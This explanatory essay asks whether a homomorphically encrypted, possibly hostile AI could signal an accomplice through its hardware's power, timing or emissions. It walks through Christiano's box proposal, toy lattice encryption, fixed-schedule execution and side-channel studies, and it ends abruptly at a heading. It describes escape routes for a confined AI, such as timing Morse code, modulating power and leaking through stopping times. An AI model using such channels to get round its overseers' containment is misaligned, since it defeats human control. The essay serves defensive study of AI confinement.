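# Why a homomorphically encrypted AI cannot signal through its hardware's power, timing or electromagnetic emissions

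## The proposal to run an AI under encryption, and the worry about emissions

Homomorphic encryption is a family of methods for computing on data without decrypting it. It is usually used to protect privacy. For example, a hospital could have a cloud company analyse its patient records without letting the company read any of them. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010), Paul Christiano proposed using homomorphic encryption to run a possibly dangerous AI, so that the AI could work on a problem without being able to affect or contact anything outside.

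One worry about the proposal is that an AI with no network connection or screen could still try to send a message through the physical behaviour of its hardware. A program controls what its computer does, and people with the right instruments can measure that activity from outside. Processors draw more power for some operations than for others, take longer over some inputs, and give off heat and faint radio noise. The question is whether encryption prevents this signalling, even if the AI adapts its behaviour as it runs and an accomplice is measuring the hardware and knows what to look for.

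### The confinement problem

The worry is much older than modern AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Even a program that cannot write files or send messages could hide information in the bill for its services. It could also vary how much computation, input and output it does, which changes the speed of the whole machine, and a second program could detect the changes. Noise makes this last channel slower, but Lampson pointed out that a suitable code can still get the message through reliably, however small the effect on the machine's speed, provided it is not zero.

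Lampson called paths like this one, which nobody intended for carrying information, covert channels. A program signals through a covert channel on purpose, whereas a side channel is an unintended leak through a machine's physical behaviour. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2023) retells a wartime example of a side channel. The American military enciphered messages on a Bell Telephone machine called the 131-B2, using a cipher that is provably unbreakable in theory. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed by accident that the machine gave off radio pulses as it combined the message with the key, and that the spikes on an oscilloscope some distance away matched the secret message. Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list power consumption among the covert channels, and researchers have since shown that ordinary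 software can send data through a computer's physical emissions.

Lampson proposed a remedy he called masking. The customer decides what goes into every channel that the program might misuse, and the operating system enforces the decision, for instance by slowing the program down or making pointless disk requests. He warned that this could be inefficient. He also doubted that anyone could rigorously list all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity, and masking doesn't block a channel that is missing from the list. This problem is worse with a superintelligent program, which might find a channel that its keepers had never thought of. Encryption is appealing largely because an argument from encryption, if it works, needs no such list.

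### Computing on what one cannot read

Encryption turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a ciphertext that no one can read without the right key. Public-key encryption uses a public key, which can only encrypt and so can be shared with everyone, and a secret key, which decrypts.

Modern schemes aim for chosen-plaintext security. An attacker who picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them should be unable to tell which it is, except by guessing or by doing an infeasible amount of computation. A scheme that always encrypted a message to the same ciphertext would fail this test, because the attacker could encrypt both messages with the public key and compare the results with the ciphertext they received. Each encryption therefore mixes in fresh secret random numbers, called the encryption coins, so two encryptions of the same message look unrelated.

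A scheme is homomorphic if people without the secret key can still do useful work on the ciphertexts. This sounds contradictory, but a toy scheme on whole numbers shows how it can happen. Let the secret key be an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a single bit, take a small random number, even if the bit is 0 and odd if it is 1, and add a random multiple of 101. Here are two encryptions of the bit 1:

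- 3 + 7 × 101 = 710
- 5 + 12 × 101 = 1217

To decrypt, divide by 101 and look at the remainder: odd means 1 and even means 0.

Someone who does not know the number 101 can still add and multiply 710 and 1217. The sum is 1927, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 101 and so decrypts to 0. The product is 864,070, which leaves a remainder of 15 and so decrypts to 1. The addition worked out whether the two hidden bits differ (they do not), and the multiplication whether both are 1 (they are). The person doing the arithmetic learned neither the bits nor the answers. Numbers this small protect nothing, and this version has no public key. To add one, the owner of the secret number publishes a list of encryptions of 0, and anyone can then encrypt a bit by adding a random selection from the list to it.

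Those two operations, together with the constant 1, are enough to build any computation of a fixed size. But the remainders grow with every step, and once they outgrow the secret number, the answers are wrong. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos raised the possibility of unlimited computing on encrypted data in 1978, and Craig Gentry found the first scheme that could reduce the remainders and continue computing in 2009. Schemes that can do this are called fully homomorphic.

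### Why a program can be the encrypted data

The examples so far encrypt only data, but an AI is a program. Some of Christiano's first readers saw this as a problem. One objected that Gentry's result covers an AI's inputs but not the AI itself, and cited a theorem by Boaz Barak and colleagues that, according to this reader, rules out encrypting source code for someone else to run.

Christiano answered that encrypting a program is the same as encrypting its inputs, because any program can be the input to an interpreter, which is a program that reads another program and carries out its instructions. The interpreter can be public. It runs homomorphically on an encrypted input that contains the AI's code and whatever the AI is to work on. Barak's theorem concerns a different goal, obfuscation, which hides a program's code but gives readable outputs to anyone who runs it. Someone who runs a program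 under homomorphic encryption gets only encrypted outputs.

*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026) illustrates the arrangement with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The starting pattern can encode a program. Alice encrypts the pattern, and Bob repeatedly applies the rule to cells he cannot read. He learns only that he is running the Game of Life and for how many steps. A neural network can be run the same way. A commenter on the 2010 post suggested letting the operator know which simulated neurons connect to which, while keeping everything else about them encrypted.

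The processor executes the interpreter's instructions, not the AI's, and the AI is part of the encrypted material that the interpreter works on. Another early reader instead pictured an AI running directly on the processor, working on encrypted data, and experimenting with the radiation from individual machine instructions until it could interfere with a nearby wireless signal.

### Christiano's box

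Christiano posted the idea on LessWrong, a discussion site. He called himself a cryptographer at the time, not an AI researcher, though he later became known for work on AI alignment. He imagined being handed the design of a self-improving AI called Hal. Hal might be hostile, but it might also be able to do something its owners cannot, such as write a second AI whose good behaviour an automatic test could certify. The owners could decline to read anything Hal writes until it has passed the test, but they would still have to run Hal on a physical computer. Christiano said it is hard to judge how useful channels such as heat and electromagnetic radiation would be to a superintelligence.

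In his procedure, the owners encrypt Hal and run it homomorphically, and Hal writes its encrypted answer to an output channel. After a set time they destroy Hal, run the test on the answer while it is still encrypted, and decrypt a single bit that shows whether the answer passed. If it did, they run the new AI homomorphically too and decrypt only its output; otherwise they do nothing more.

The central claim applies before anyone decrypts anything. Christiano wrote that if the owners keep the encrypted AI sufficiently isolated from the secret key, "the AI's execution has no computationally detectable effect on the rest of the world". The computer still gives off heat, sound and radiation like any other, but "computationally" means that no observer with a feasible amount of computing power could tell from these emissions whether it is running Hal or some harmless program of the same size.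 He argued that an observer who could tell would have broken the encryption.

Much of the early criticism was about the other half of the plan, the automatic test for good behaviour. Several readers thought the test would be at least as hard to build as a safe AI. Christiano agreed that it was the weak point and added a note saying that the real subject was the quarantine, which would work just as well for a problem with one checkable answer. Whether Hal can signal through the hardware does not depend on the test, so it can be left out here.

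Another criticism is that encryption would make the AI too slow. In the comments, Christiano guessed that with the cryptography of 2010 and dedicated hardware, a program might optimistically run "only a couple billion times slower". *FHE Can't Save Us* (2024), a critique on the same site, puts the slowdown at between a thousand and a million times and concludes that nobody will box a frontier AI this way in time for it to matter. That is a serious objection to using the idea, though the critique explicitly does not claim that the idea is flawed in theory.

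### The Morse code objection

In 2010, soon after the proposal appeared, a commenter suggested that the AI could spell out a threat in its pattern of branches, the points where a program takes one path or another. Christiano replied that the AI could not signal at all to someone watching the program run, who could not even tell whether it had given up and was sitting idle.

A fuller version appeared in the same comment section years later. It dates from January 2018 at the earliest, because it mentions Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that became public that month. The critic thought Christiano too optimistic, arguing that the AI needs only some leakage, not full control of the hardware or an exact idea of how its computations affect the outside world. Timing attacks have defeated cryptographic protocols that were secure on paper, and the critic asked why this one should be different.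 As a first attempt, the critic suggested that the AI might send a Morse code made of pauses (or tight loops with the same effect), long computations and short ones. The critic called this scheme naive, but asked whether anyone believed that a superintelligence would fail to find a better one.

The critic's general point is right, and Lampson made it in 1973: any effect above zero is enough to send a signal. Christiano therefore needs to show that the AI's influence on the emissions is undetectable, not just small.

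He replied that it is. He argued that someone "living inside the computation" cannot affect the outside without breaking the cryptographic assumption. He also rejected the comparison with ordinary timing attacks, because those exploit a machine that handles the secret key or the readable message. On Morse code, he wrote that it is impossible to give a homomorphically encrypted computation the ability to pause, and asked how one would try. The machine's sequence of operations does not depend on what the AI is thinking, which is also why such computations are slow. He asserted more than he proved in this short reply, but he did identify what a proof would have to show.

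Christiano ended by saying that he still thought the cryptography in the post was fine, but that he no longer endorsed the proposal or considered it interesting. He added that obfuscation, for which credible proposals had appeared since 2010, would now be the more natural tool, though an even less competitive one. He did not retract the claim about emissions.

### Who knows what

Testing that claim involves four parties. The boxed program is the untrusted AI, whose code, memory and inputs exist on the machine only in encrypted form. The evaluator is the computer that runs it. The key holder is the person or device with the secret key, located well away from the evaluator. For simplicity, the key holder also does the encrypting. The accomplice is an outsider who wants to receive the boxed program's message.

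In his reply to the Morse code objection, Christiano noted that the usual security model treats the computer that encrypts as trusted and the computer that evaluates as an adversary that may leak anything it holds. We can therefore assume that the accomplice has a perfect recording of the emissions and a copy of everything stored on the evaluator. If the boxed program cannot get a message to this accomplice, it cannot get one to someone who only has an antenna near the building.

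| Party | Has | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed program | Its own code, memory and inputs; full knowledge of the encryption scheme, the public keys and the design of the evaluator; any secrets it shares with the accomplice | The secret key; the encryption coins |
| Evaluator | The public keys; the interpreter; the ciphertexts; the size of the encrypted program and the number of steps to run | The secret key; the encryption coins; any readable part of the boxed program |
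| Key holder | The secret key; the encryption coins; the choice of what to decrypt, if anything | Any physical connection through which the evaluator could pick up the key |
| Accomplice | Every emission of the evaluator; everything the evaluator stores; the boxed program's original source code; a seed or codebook shared with the boxed program | The secret key; the encryption coins; unlimited computing power |

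## How the machine runs an encrypted program on a fixed schedule

Christiano's reply to the Morse code objection depends on the evaluator carrying out the same operations in the same order, whatever the boxed program is computing. Ordinary computers, by contrast, skip work they don't need, stop when they have finished, and take different paths through a program depending on the data. This section explains why the evaluator cannot do any of these things, starting with a single encrypted bit and building up to a whole program.

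### Encrypting a bit

The whole-number scheme described earlier is easy to follow, but all modern schemes rest on some variant of a problem called learning with errors (LWE), according to *HEIR* (Ali, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a compiler that turns ordinary programs into homomorphic ones.

The learning with errors problem is to recover a secret list of numbers from a set of equations that are each slightly wrong. Regev (2024) points out in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, a revised version of a 2005 paper, that exact equations would be easy to solve with ordinary algebra. Small random errors seem to make the problem far harder, and Regev built an encryption scheme on that difficulty.

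The secret key is a list of numbers, s. To encrypt a bit m, pick a random list a of the same length and a small random error e, and compute

b = a·s + e + m·(q/2) mod q

Here a·s means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results. "Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q, so the numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The ciphertext is the pair (a, b), and the small error e stays secret. To decrypt, the key holder computes b − a·s, which leaves e if the bit is 0 and e + q/2 if the bit is 1. The bit is therefore 0 if the result is nearer to 0, and 1 if it is nearer to q/2.

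As a small example, take q = 64 and s = (5, 11). (Regev uses a prime number for q, but 64 makes the arithmetic easier.) Let a = (17, 42) and e = 1. Then a·s is 17 × 5 + 42 × 11 = 547, which leaves a remainder of 35 when divided by 64. Adding the error gives b = 36 for the bit 0. Encrypting the bit 1 adds another 32, giving 68, which wraps around to 4.

Another encryption might use a = (9, 30) and e = −1. Then a·s leaves a remainder of 55, so b is 54 for the bit 0 and 22 for the bit 1.

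Someone who sees (17, 42) next to a 4 can't tell whether the 4 hides a 0 or a 1 without knowing s. In the toy version they could try all 4,096 possible keys, but real schemes use hundreds of secret numbers and a much larger q. Regev's public key works like the one in the whole-number scheme, except that to encrypt a 1 you add q/2 at the end.

### Adding and multiplying hidden bits

The evaluator can add these two ciphertexts entry by entry. The lists add up to (26, 72), which wraps round to (26, 8), and the two values of b add up to a new b. To decrypt the result, the key holder computes (26, 8)·s = 218, which wraps round to 26, and subtracts that from the new b.

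| Hidden bits | The two values of b | New b | New b minus 26 | Decrypts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 36 and 54 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 36 and 22 | 58 | 32 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | 4 and 54 | 58 | 32 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 and 22 | 26 | 0 | 0 |

The answer is 1 exactly when the hidden bits differ, an operation that programmers call XOR. In all four cases the evaluator did the same three additions: 17 + 9, 42 + 30, and one b plus the other. It did not look up the bits to decide what to do, and it could not have done so. (The table reuses the same a and e in every row so that the rows are easy to compare. A real encryption would use fresh ones each time.)

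The numbers being added do differ, however, and a processor may draw very slightly different power when it adds 4 and 22 than when it adds 36 and 54. A fixed schedule is therefore not enough to show that the emissions are safe. Under that schedule, the boxed program can change only the numbers inside the ciphertexts. Whether anyone can get a message out of those numbers depends on the encryption.

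Multiplication, which gives a 1 only when both bits are 1, takes more work. Some schemes multiply the two ciphertexts, which produces a longer ciphertext, and then use public key material to shrink it back to normal size. Schemes that encrypt one small number at a time often use a lookup table instead. The evaluator adds the two encrypted bits to get an encrypted 0, 1 or 2, then applies a table that turns 2 into 1 and 0 or 1 into 0. It applies the whole table without learning which entry it used.

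Every operation also affects the errors. In the toy scheme the errors 1 and −1 happened to cancel, but usually they build up, and decryption fails once the total reaches 16, a quarter of q. If each error is at most 1 in size, the evaluator can safely add as many as fifteen ciphertexts. Multiplication makes the errors grow much faster than addition does, as Ali and colleagues explain, so a long computation needs some way of reducing them.

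That method is bootstrapping. Decryption is itself a computation: subtract a·s from b and check whether the result is nearer to 0 or to q/2. The evaluator knows a and b, and its public evaluation key includes an encryption of s. So it can run the decryption procedure homomorphically, without ever seeing s or the answer. The result is a new ciphertext of the same bit, with an error whose size depends only on the bootstrapping procedure and not on how large the error was before. (Publishing an encryption of the secret key requires an extra security assumption, known as circular security.)

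The evaluator can't measure how large a ciphertext's error has become without the secret key, so it can't wait to bootstrap until a particular ciphertext needs it. Someone has to work out in advance how large the errors could get and schedule the bootstraps from that. In HEIR, the compiler inserts them before the program runs.

### What happens to a pause

Suppose the boxed program tries to send Morse code by doing a long computation when the message bit m is 1 and nothing when m is 0. On an ordinary computer, the processor reads m and either does the work or skips it, and anyone measuring its power consumption can tell which it did.

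The evaluator can't read m, so it can't choose. It has to replace the choice with arithmetic. Let x be the result of the long computation and y the result of doing nothing, which is just the data as it was before. The evaluator computes

m·x + (1 − m)·y

The formula m × x + (1 − m) × y equals x if m is 1 and y if m is 0. Engineers call this a multiplexer. If x is 7 and y is 3, then m = 1 gives 1 × 7 + 0 × 3 = 7, and m = 0 gives 0 × 7 + 1 × 3 = 3. The evaluator needs x in both cases, so it does the whole long computation even when m is 0 and the program is meant to do nothing. It then discards x without being able to detect that it has done so. The attempted signal therefore changes which encrypted value is kept, but not how long the machine works.

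This is a standard technique for computing on hidden data. *HACCLE* (2020) presents a compiler for secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their data. Its example program finds the largest number in a list by going through the entries and storing an entry if it is larger than the largest so far. When the comparison is secret, the compiler turns this "if" into the same formula. The program then recalculates the largest number at every entry, though it often stays the same.

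### Loops and early exits

A program could also signal by varying how many times it repeats a step. Under homomorphic encryption, the number of repetitions must be public and fixed in advance. *Making Your Program Oblivious* (2023), a comparison of ways to hide a program's behaviour from observers, explains that compilers for this kind of computation write out a loop as a list of steps, with one copy of the loop's body for each repetition up to a given limit. If the programmer gives no limit, the compiler uses the largest number the data type allows.

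A loop also runs to its full length even when the program could have stopped early. For example, a program searching 100 entries for a name might find it at the third. On an ordinary machine it would stop there, and the time it took would reveal roughly where the name was. The homomorphic version keeps an encrypted bit that records whether the search is over. It still goes through the other 97 entries, and at each one a multiplexer keeps the earlier result if the bit is 1.

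The compiled program can look very different from the original. Ali and colleagues show what HEIR does with a loop that multiplies two encrypted lists of eight numbers and adds up the products. Their scheme holds a whole list in one ciphertext, so a single operation does all eight multiplications. The evaluator then shifts the list of products by four places and adds the shifted copy to the original. It repeats this on the result with a shift of two places, then one, and gets the total after a few finishing steps. The compiler set this sequence of operations before there were any numbers to multiply.

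### Reading and writing memory

Memory is harder to deal with. Programs constantly fetch data from addresses they have just computed, and if the evaluator read only the cell at that address, an observer could see which cell it was. The boxed program could then encode a message in its choice of addresses.

One solution is to touch every cell every time. Take a memory of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, which hold 7, 2, 9 and 4. The program wants the contents of cell 2, which is 10 in binary, so the hidden address consists of a high bit of 1 and a low bit of 0. For each cell, the evaluator computes a hidden marker that is 1 only if the address matches. For cell 2 the marker is the high bit times (1 minus the low bit), which gives 1. The markers for the other three cells all come out as 0. The evaluator then multiplies each cell by its marker and adds everything up:

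0 × 7 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 9 + 0 × 4 = 9

Writing works the same way, with a multiplexer on every cell that either puts in the new value or keeps the old one. The evaluator goes through all four cells each time, and which one gets the new value stays hidden from it.

One of Christiano's early readers pointed out how much computation this requires. With 500 megabytes of memory, every step of the program would involve about 500 million cells. Christiano agreed that running an ordinary program this way would be very slow, and suggested writing the AI in a language better suited to parallel work, such as Lisp.

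A solution that needs less computation is to visit the cells in a fixed order that doesn't depend on the data. *How to Run Turing Machines on Encrypted Data* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2013) does this for Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a long tape. A Turing machine normally moves left or right depending on what it has just read. Encryption hides this decision, so the evaluator would not know which cell to process next. The paper therefore converts the machine into one that computes the same thing but moves along the tape in a pattern known beforehand. The evaluator can then look up whether to move left or right at step 500, for example, without knowing anything about the data.

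The 1979 method for this conversion lengthens the computation only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. That is usually much less work than going through the whole memory at each step. But a Turing machine can move only one cell at a time, whereas an ordinary computer can jump to any address, so converting an ordinary program into a Turing machine also adds steps.

### One cycle of the interpreter

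Compilers like HEIR start from a program that they can read, so what the owners compile is the public interpreter, not the encrypted boxed program. In a simple design, each cycle goes like this:

1. Fetch the next instruction from the encrypted program by touching every cell that could contain it.
2. Work out what every possible kind of instruction would do to the current data: an addition, a multiplication, a comparison, a jump to another part of the program, and so on.
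3. Use multiplexers to keep the result of the instruction that the program actually contains, and discard the rest.
4. Write the result back to memory, again touching every cell, and update the hidden record of where the program has got to.

The evaluator repeats this cycle a set number of times and then stops. This is why Christiano asked how anyone would even try to give the program the ability to pause. The closest thing to a pause is an instruction that does nothing, but the evaluator performs exactly as many operations for it as for a multiplication, because it computes the multiplication anyway and discards the result. A tight loop, the critic's other suggestion, only uses cycles that the evaluator would have run anyway. Even a program that crashes or finishes early doesn't change the schedule, because the interpreter keeps processing data that no longer change.

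The processor may pause for reasons unrelated to the boxed program, for example because the operating system has other tasks to run. The program cannot influence these pauses, so it cannot use them to send a message.

### When the software takes shortcuts

Real software for homomorphic encryption sometimes skips work. TFHE-rs, an open-source library from the company Zama, accepts "trivial ciphertexts", which have the format of a ciphertext but hide nothing. In the toy scheme, a trivial encryption of 1 would be a = (0, 0) and b = 32, which anyone can read. Zama's *Debugging* guide recommends trivial ciphertexts for testing, because the library computes with them much faster, but warns that they are not secure.

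Whether a ciphertext is trivial depends on which public operations produced it, not on the value inside. The boxed program therefore can't signal its accomplice by turning some of its data into trivial ciphertexts to speed up the machine. A constant in the interpreter may be trivial, and so may the result of multiplying a ciphertext by a public 0. But when the boxed program multiplies something by a hidden 0, the evaluator gets an ordinary ciphertext that looks like any other. According to Zama, if even one input to a computation is a real ciphertext, the library does the computation fully under encryption.

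Software might also save time when a number in a ciphertext, such as an entry of a, is 0. The running time would then vary slightly from one ciphertext to the next, but the variation would still come from the ciphertexts themselves, and the accomplice already has a copy of those.

### What stays visible

Encryption doesn't hide everything about the computation. The documentation for Zama's *tfhe 1.6.1* states that the server has to know the circuit it evaluates, meaning the full list of operations and how they connect. In the case of a boxed program, an observer can therefore see:

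- the interpreter and its schedule of operations
- how much space the encrypted program and its memory take up
- how many cycles the evaluator runs
- how many ciphertexts it produces as output, and when

None of this can carry a message if the owners decide it before the run and the boxed program cannot influence it. A normal program can request more memory when it runs out, but here the request would be visible, so the owners have to set aside a fixed amount at the start. The output also has to have a fixed length. If the owners allow one megabyte, the program has to truncate a longer answer and pad a shorter one with encrypted blanks.

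One of Christiano's readers proposed letting the operator see which neurons in a neural network connect to which. This is harmless if people chose the connections, but a hostile AI that designed its own network could have hidden a message in the connections before anyone encrypted it. It could also have hidden a message in the size of its code, which the owners can hide by padding the code to a standard length.

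### The cost of never stopping early

Since the evaluator can't see when the program has finished, the owners have to allow enough cycles for the longest run they want to support, and the machine has to run all of them every time. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of the simplex algorithm, which finds the best solution to problems such as allocating resources. It is fast on most problems in practice but takes exponentially long on a few rare ones. A homomorphic version that covered every case would take exponentially long on all of them. Under the same rule, a chatbot would need as much computation for a one-word answer as for the longest answer it can give.

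Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to avoid this if the data's owner accepts that others will learn how long the program ran. In their scheme, the evaluator receives special keys for a series of versions of the program, each limited to a set number of steps. The first runs for 2 steps, the next for 4, then 8, 16 and so on, and each produces either the answer or a symbol meaning that it ran out of time. The evaluator tries them in order and stops at the first one that succeeds. In total it simulates less than four times as many steps as the program needed, however long the worst case is. The construction relies on a strong new assumption, which they prove only in an idealised mathematical model.

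Their paper is about privacy, where the program is normally not trying to leak anything. Even so, they see a danger in revealing the running time. An evaluator who could run its own programs on the encrypted data might learn all of the data from their running times. To prevent this, they bind the program and the data together, so that the evaluator can only run the program the owner picked. This doesn't help with a boxed AI, because the program the owner picked is the one trying to send a message.

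If an observer can distinguish T possible stopping times, a program can leak up to log₂(T) bits by using each time to stand for a different message. With 2²⁰ possible times, or about a million, that is 20 bits. To send a 20-bit message, the program would treat it as a number and stop after that many steps. Reporting the time less precisely reduces the leak but doesn't remove it.

| What the observer learns about stopping | Possible outcomes | Most the program can send per run |
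|---|---|---|
| The exact step, out of about a million | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| The time, rounded up to a power of two | 20 | about 4.3 bits |
| Whether it finished by a deadline | 2 | 1 bit |
| Nothing, because every run has the same length | 1 | 0 bits |

These amounts are small, but they add up over repeated runs. Even at 4.3 bits per run, the program could send more than 500 characters of text in a thousand runs. A fixed running time leaks nothing, however often the owners run the program.

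This leak also requires a deliberate choice. In ordinary homomorphic evaluation, the bit that records whether the program has finished is encrypted like everything else. It becomes visible only if someone decrypts it or uses a special scheme like the one above. Revealing it is tempting because it could save a lot of computing time.

### Why encrypted chatbots leak anyway

Researchers have recently shown that eavesdroppers can learn a surprising amount from encrypted conversations with chatbots. At first sight, this suggests that encryption cannot stop a program from signalling through timing.

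In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied what an internet provider, or someone on the same wifi network, could learn from encrypted chatbot traffic. They picked one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal, and wrote 100 versions of the question. They sent these to 28 commercial language models, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions, and recorded only the sizes of the encrypted packets and the gaps between them. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from these recordings. In a projection where one conversation in 10,000 was about money laundering, the classifiers for 17 of the models could identify 5% to 20% of those conversations with no false alarms.

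Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with 10 models. They could identify the model from the encrypted traffic alone with 97.7% accuracy. They could also tell which of six kinds of request the user had made, such as writing code or summarising a text, about 77% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing.

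Neither study broke the encryption. Chatbot services encrypt messages only while they travel between the user and the company, so the model works on readable text. The service sends each piece of the answer as soon as it is ready. Longer words make larger packets because this kind of encryption adds the same small amount of data to every message. The timing also depends on the content. McDonald and Bar Or describe earlier work by Carlini and Nasr on methods that speed up language models by producing easy words faster than hard ones. An observer can therefore learn something about the text from the timing of the packets.

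A homomorphic evaluator cannot use methods that do less computation for easy words, because it cannot detect which words are easy. It also cannot send a piece of the answer as soon as it is ready, because it cannot detect when that is. It produces the same number of ciphertexts at the same points in the schedule, whether they contain a long essay or only blanks.

McDonald and Bar Or also tested defences for ordinary chatbots, including adding random padding to the packets and sending several words at once. Each made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. Companies that run chatbots want to answer quickly and cheaply, which makes it difficult to remove every difference in size and timing. The fixed schedule removes these differences, but it requires the machine to do the maximum amount of work every time.

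### How slow it is

That overhead adds to the overhead of encryption. Ali and colleagues report that on an ordinary processor, one bootstrap takes on the order of milliseconds in schemes that encrypt a single value at a time, and seconds in schemes that pack a list of values into each ciphertext. But a list can hold between about 1,000 and 131,000 values, so the time per value can be lower. For example, if a bootstrap took five seconds for the largest lists, that would be about 40 microseconds per value.

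Suppose a boxed program has only 1,000 bits of memory, and the evaluator processes every bit in each cycle, taking one millisecond per bit. Each instruction then takes at least a second on a single processor core, which could run about a billion ordinary instructions in that time. Parallel hardware would help, but a realistic AI would need vastly more memory.

Nobody would therefore want to run a large AI through a general-purpose interpreter. A directly compiled neural network needs much less computation, but its owners must be willing to reveal its structure. Most neural networks already do nearly the same arithmetic on every input, with few decisions about what to do next. Ali and colleagues mention this lack of branching as one reason why neural networks have been easier for homomorphic compilers to handle than general programs. Some parts are still difficult, because homomorphic schemes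 can only add and multiply directly. Other functions, including many that neural networks apply between layers, need lookup tables or approximations.

Some techniques that reduce computation in modern language models would also stop working. For example, many models contain a lot of smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. Under encryption, the evaluator can't determine which experts a word needs, so it has to run them all.

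## Why a readable emission would break the encryption

The fixed schedule determines which operations the evaluator performs, but a processor uses more power for some numbers than for others, even when it performs the same operation on them. Researchers have measured these differences, and some are large. The argument that the boxed program can't signal through them is consistent with those measurements, because it relies on the numbers inside the evaluator being ciphertexts.

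### How much the hardware gives away

Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, had an Nvidia A100 multiply large matrices, which are grids of numbers. The A100 is a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the computation in modern AI. When all the entries in each matrix were the same, the chip drew about 239 watts. When the entries were random, it drew about 398 watts, 67% more, with the same software and matrix size. The chip also ran about 4% more slowly. An AMD central processor drew 19% more power for the random numbers but took the same time.

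The likely cause is that transistors use energy when they switch on or off. If a circuit receives the same number twice in a row, few of its transistors need to switch.

Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, found power differences of up to 38% with smaller matrices. Sorting the entries or replacing some of them with zeros lowered the power, while the running time stayed the same to within about a microsecond. They suggest saving electricity by rearranging the neurons within a neural network's layers, which doesn't change the answer. An unencrypted AI that could rearrange its own neurons could presumably send a message this way, by varying its power consumption without changing its answers or the number of multiplications.

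Data can also affect a processor's speed. Modern processors lower their clock speed when they reach a limit on power or heat, so numbers that need more power can make the same program run more slowly. In *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues (2022) had an Intel processor repeat the same instructions on a 64-digit binary number that contained 16, 32 or 48 ones. The clock switched between 4.3 and 4.4 gigahertz in all three cases, but it spent more time at the lower speed when there were more ones. In further tests, the number of ones changed the power by up to 1.11 watts, the number of digits that flipped from one value to the next changed it by up to 0.75 watts, and the position of the ones changed it by up to 0.12 watts. According to the researchers' website, *Hertzbleed Attack*, a processor may run at one speed when it computes 2022 + 23823 and at another when it computes 2022 +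 24436.

Wang and colleagues used this effect to steal secret keys from servers running SIKE, an encryption method that other cryptographers later broke in a different way. The software performed the same steps for every key, which was the standard defence against timing attacks. They sent the server messages designed to turn much of its calculation into zeros if one bit of the key differed from the bit before it. Processing zeros takes less power, so the processor ran faster and replied sooner. By timing the replies over a network, they recovered all 378 bits of the key in 36 hours from one version of the software and 89 hours from another. They also used the effect to build a covert channel.

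A difference in power does not always become a difference in speed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews the GPU measurements and reports that they don't show power differences affecting speed on every chip or with every matrix size.

Still, the critic who proposed Morse code was right that a program can leak information through timing even if it always performs the same steps. The fixed schedule keeps the number of operations the same in every run, but the time they take can vary.

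The owners could try to remove these differences one at a time. When Wang and colleagues turned off a feature that lets the processor run faster than its base speed, for example, the clock speed stayed constant in their experiments. But turning it off makes the machine much slower, doesn't work on every system, and leaves the differences in power. Removing differences one at a time also blocks only the channels that somebody has thought of, as Lampson's masking does.

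### What the measurements show when the data is encrypted

In these experiments, the processor worked on the data itself or, in the SIKE attack, used the secret key. The evaluator has only ciphertexts and public keys. The toy scheme with q = 64 and the secret key s = (5, 11) shows why this difference matters.

Suppose the evaluator's power consumption depends only on how many ones there are in b, written as a six-digit binary number. Here are four encryptions, with the value of b for each possible hidden bit:

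| a | e | b if the bit is 0 | b if the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (17, 42) | 1 | 36 = 100100, two 1s | 4 = 000100, one 1 |
| (9, 30) | −1 | 54 = 110110, four 1s | 22 = 010110, three 1s |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 22 = 010110, three 1s | 54 = 110110, four 1s |
| (6, 15) | 1 | 4 = 000100, one 1 | 36 = 100100, two 1s |

In every row, changing the hidden bit changes the number of ones and therefore the power. But a hidden 1 lowers the power in the first two rows and raises it in the last two. If someone measures three ones, the hidden bit could be 0 or 1. The boxed program doesn't know a or e, so it can't tell which value of the bit would raise the power.

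I chose the four rows so that they balance, but the scheme as a whole balances too. When a is random, a·s is equally likely to be any of the 64 numbers on the clock. Adding e shifts it slightly and adding 32 shifts it half-way round, but all 64 results remain equally likely. So b has the same distribution whether the hidden bit is 0 or 1, and the average number of ones is 3 in both cases. No measurement that depends only on b can tell the two apart, however accurate it is.

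This does not rule out a leak, because the evaluator works with a as well as b, and the two together determine the bit. For example, b = 54 encrypts a 0 when a is (9, 30) and a 1 when a is (2, 1). If a chip's power consumption depended on b − a·s, it would reveal the bit. Real power consumption depends on how one number differs from the next, so it may well depend on a and b together in complicated ways.

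In the form cryptographers use here, the assumption that learning with errors is difficult means that no feasible computation can distinguish pairs (a, a·s + e) from pairs whose second number is completely random. Adding q/2 to a random number gives another random number. So if encryptions of 0 look random, encryptions of 1 do too, and nobody can feasibly tell the two apart.

A single argument can cover the whole run because the evaluator computes every later ciphertext from the ones it received at the start. This makes it unnecessary to check each sum, product and bootstrap separately, which would be very hard in a long run.

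### The chosen-plaintext game

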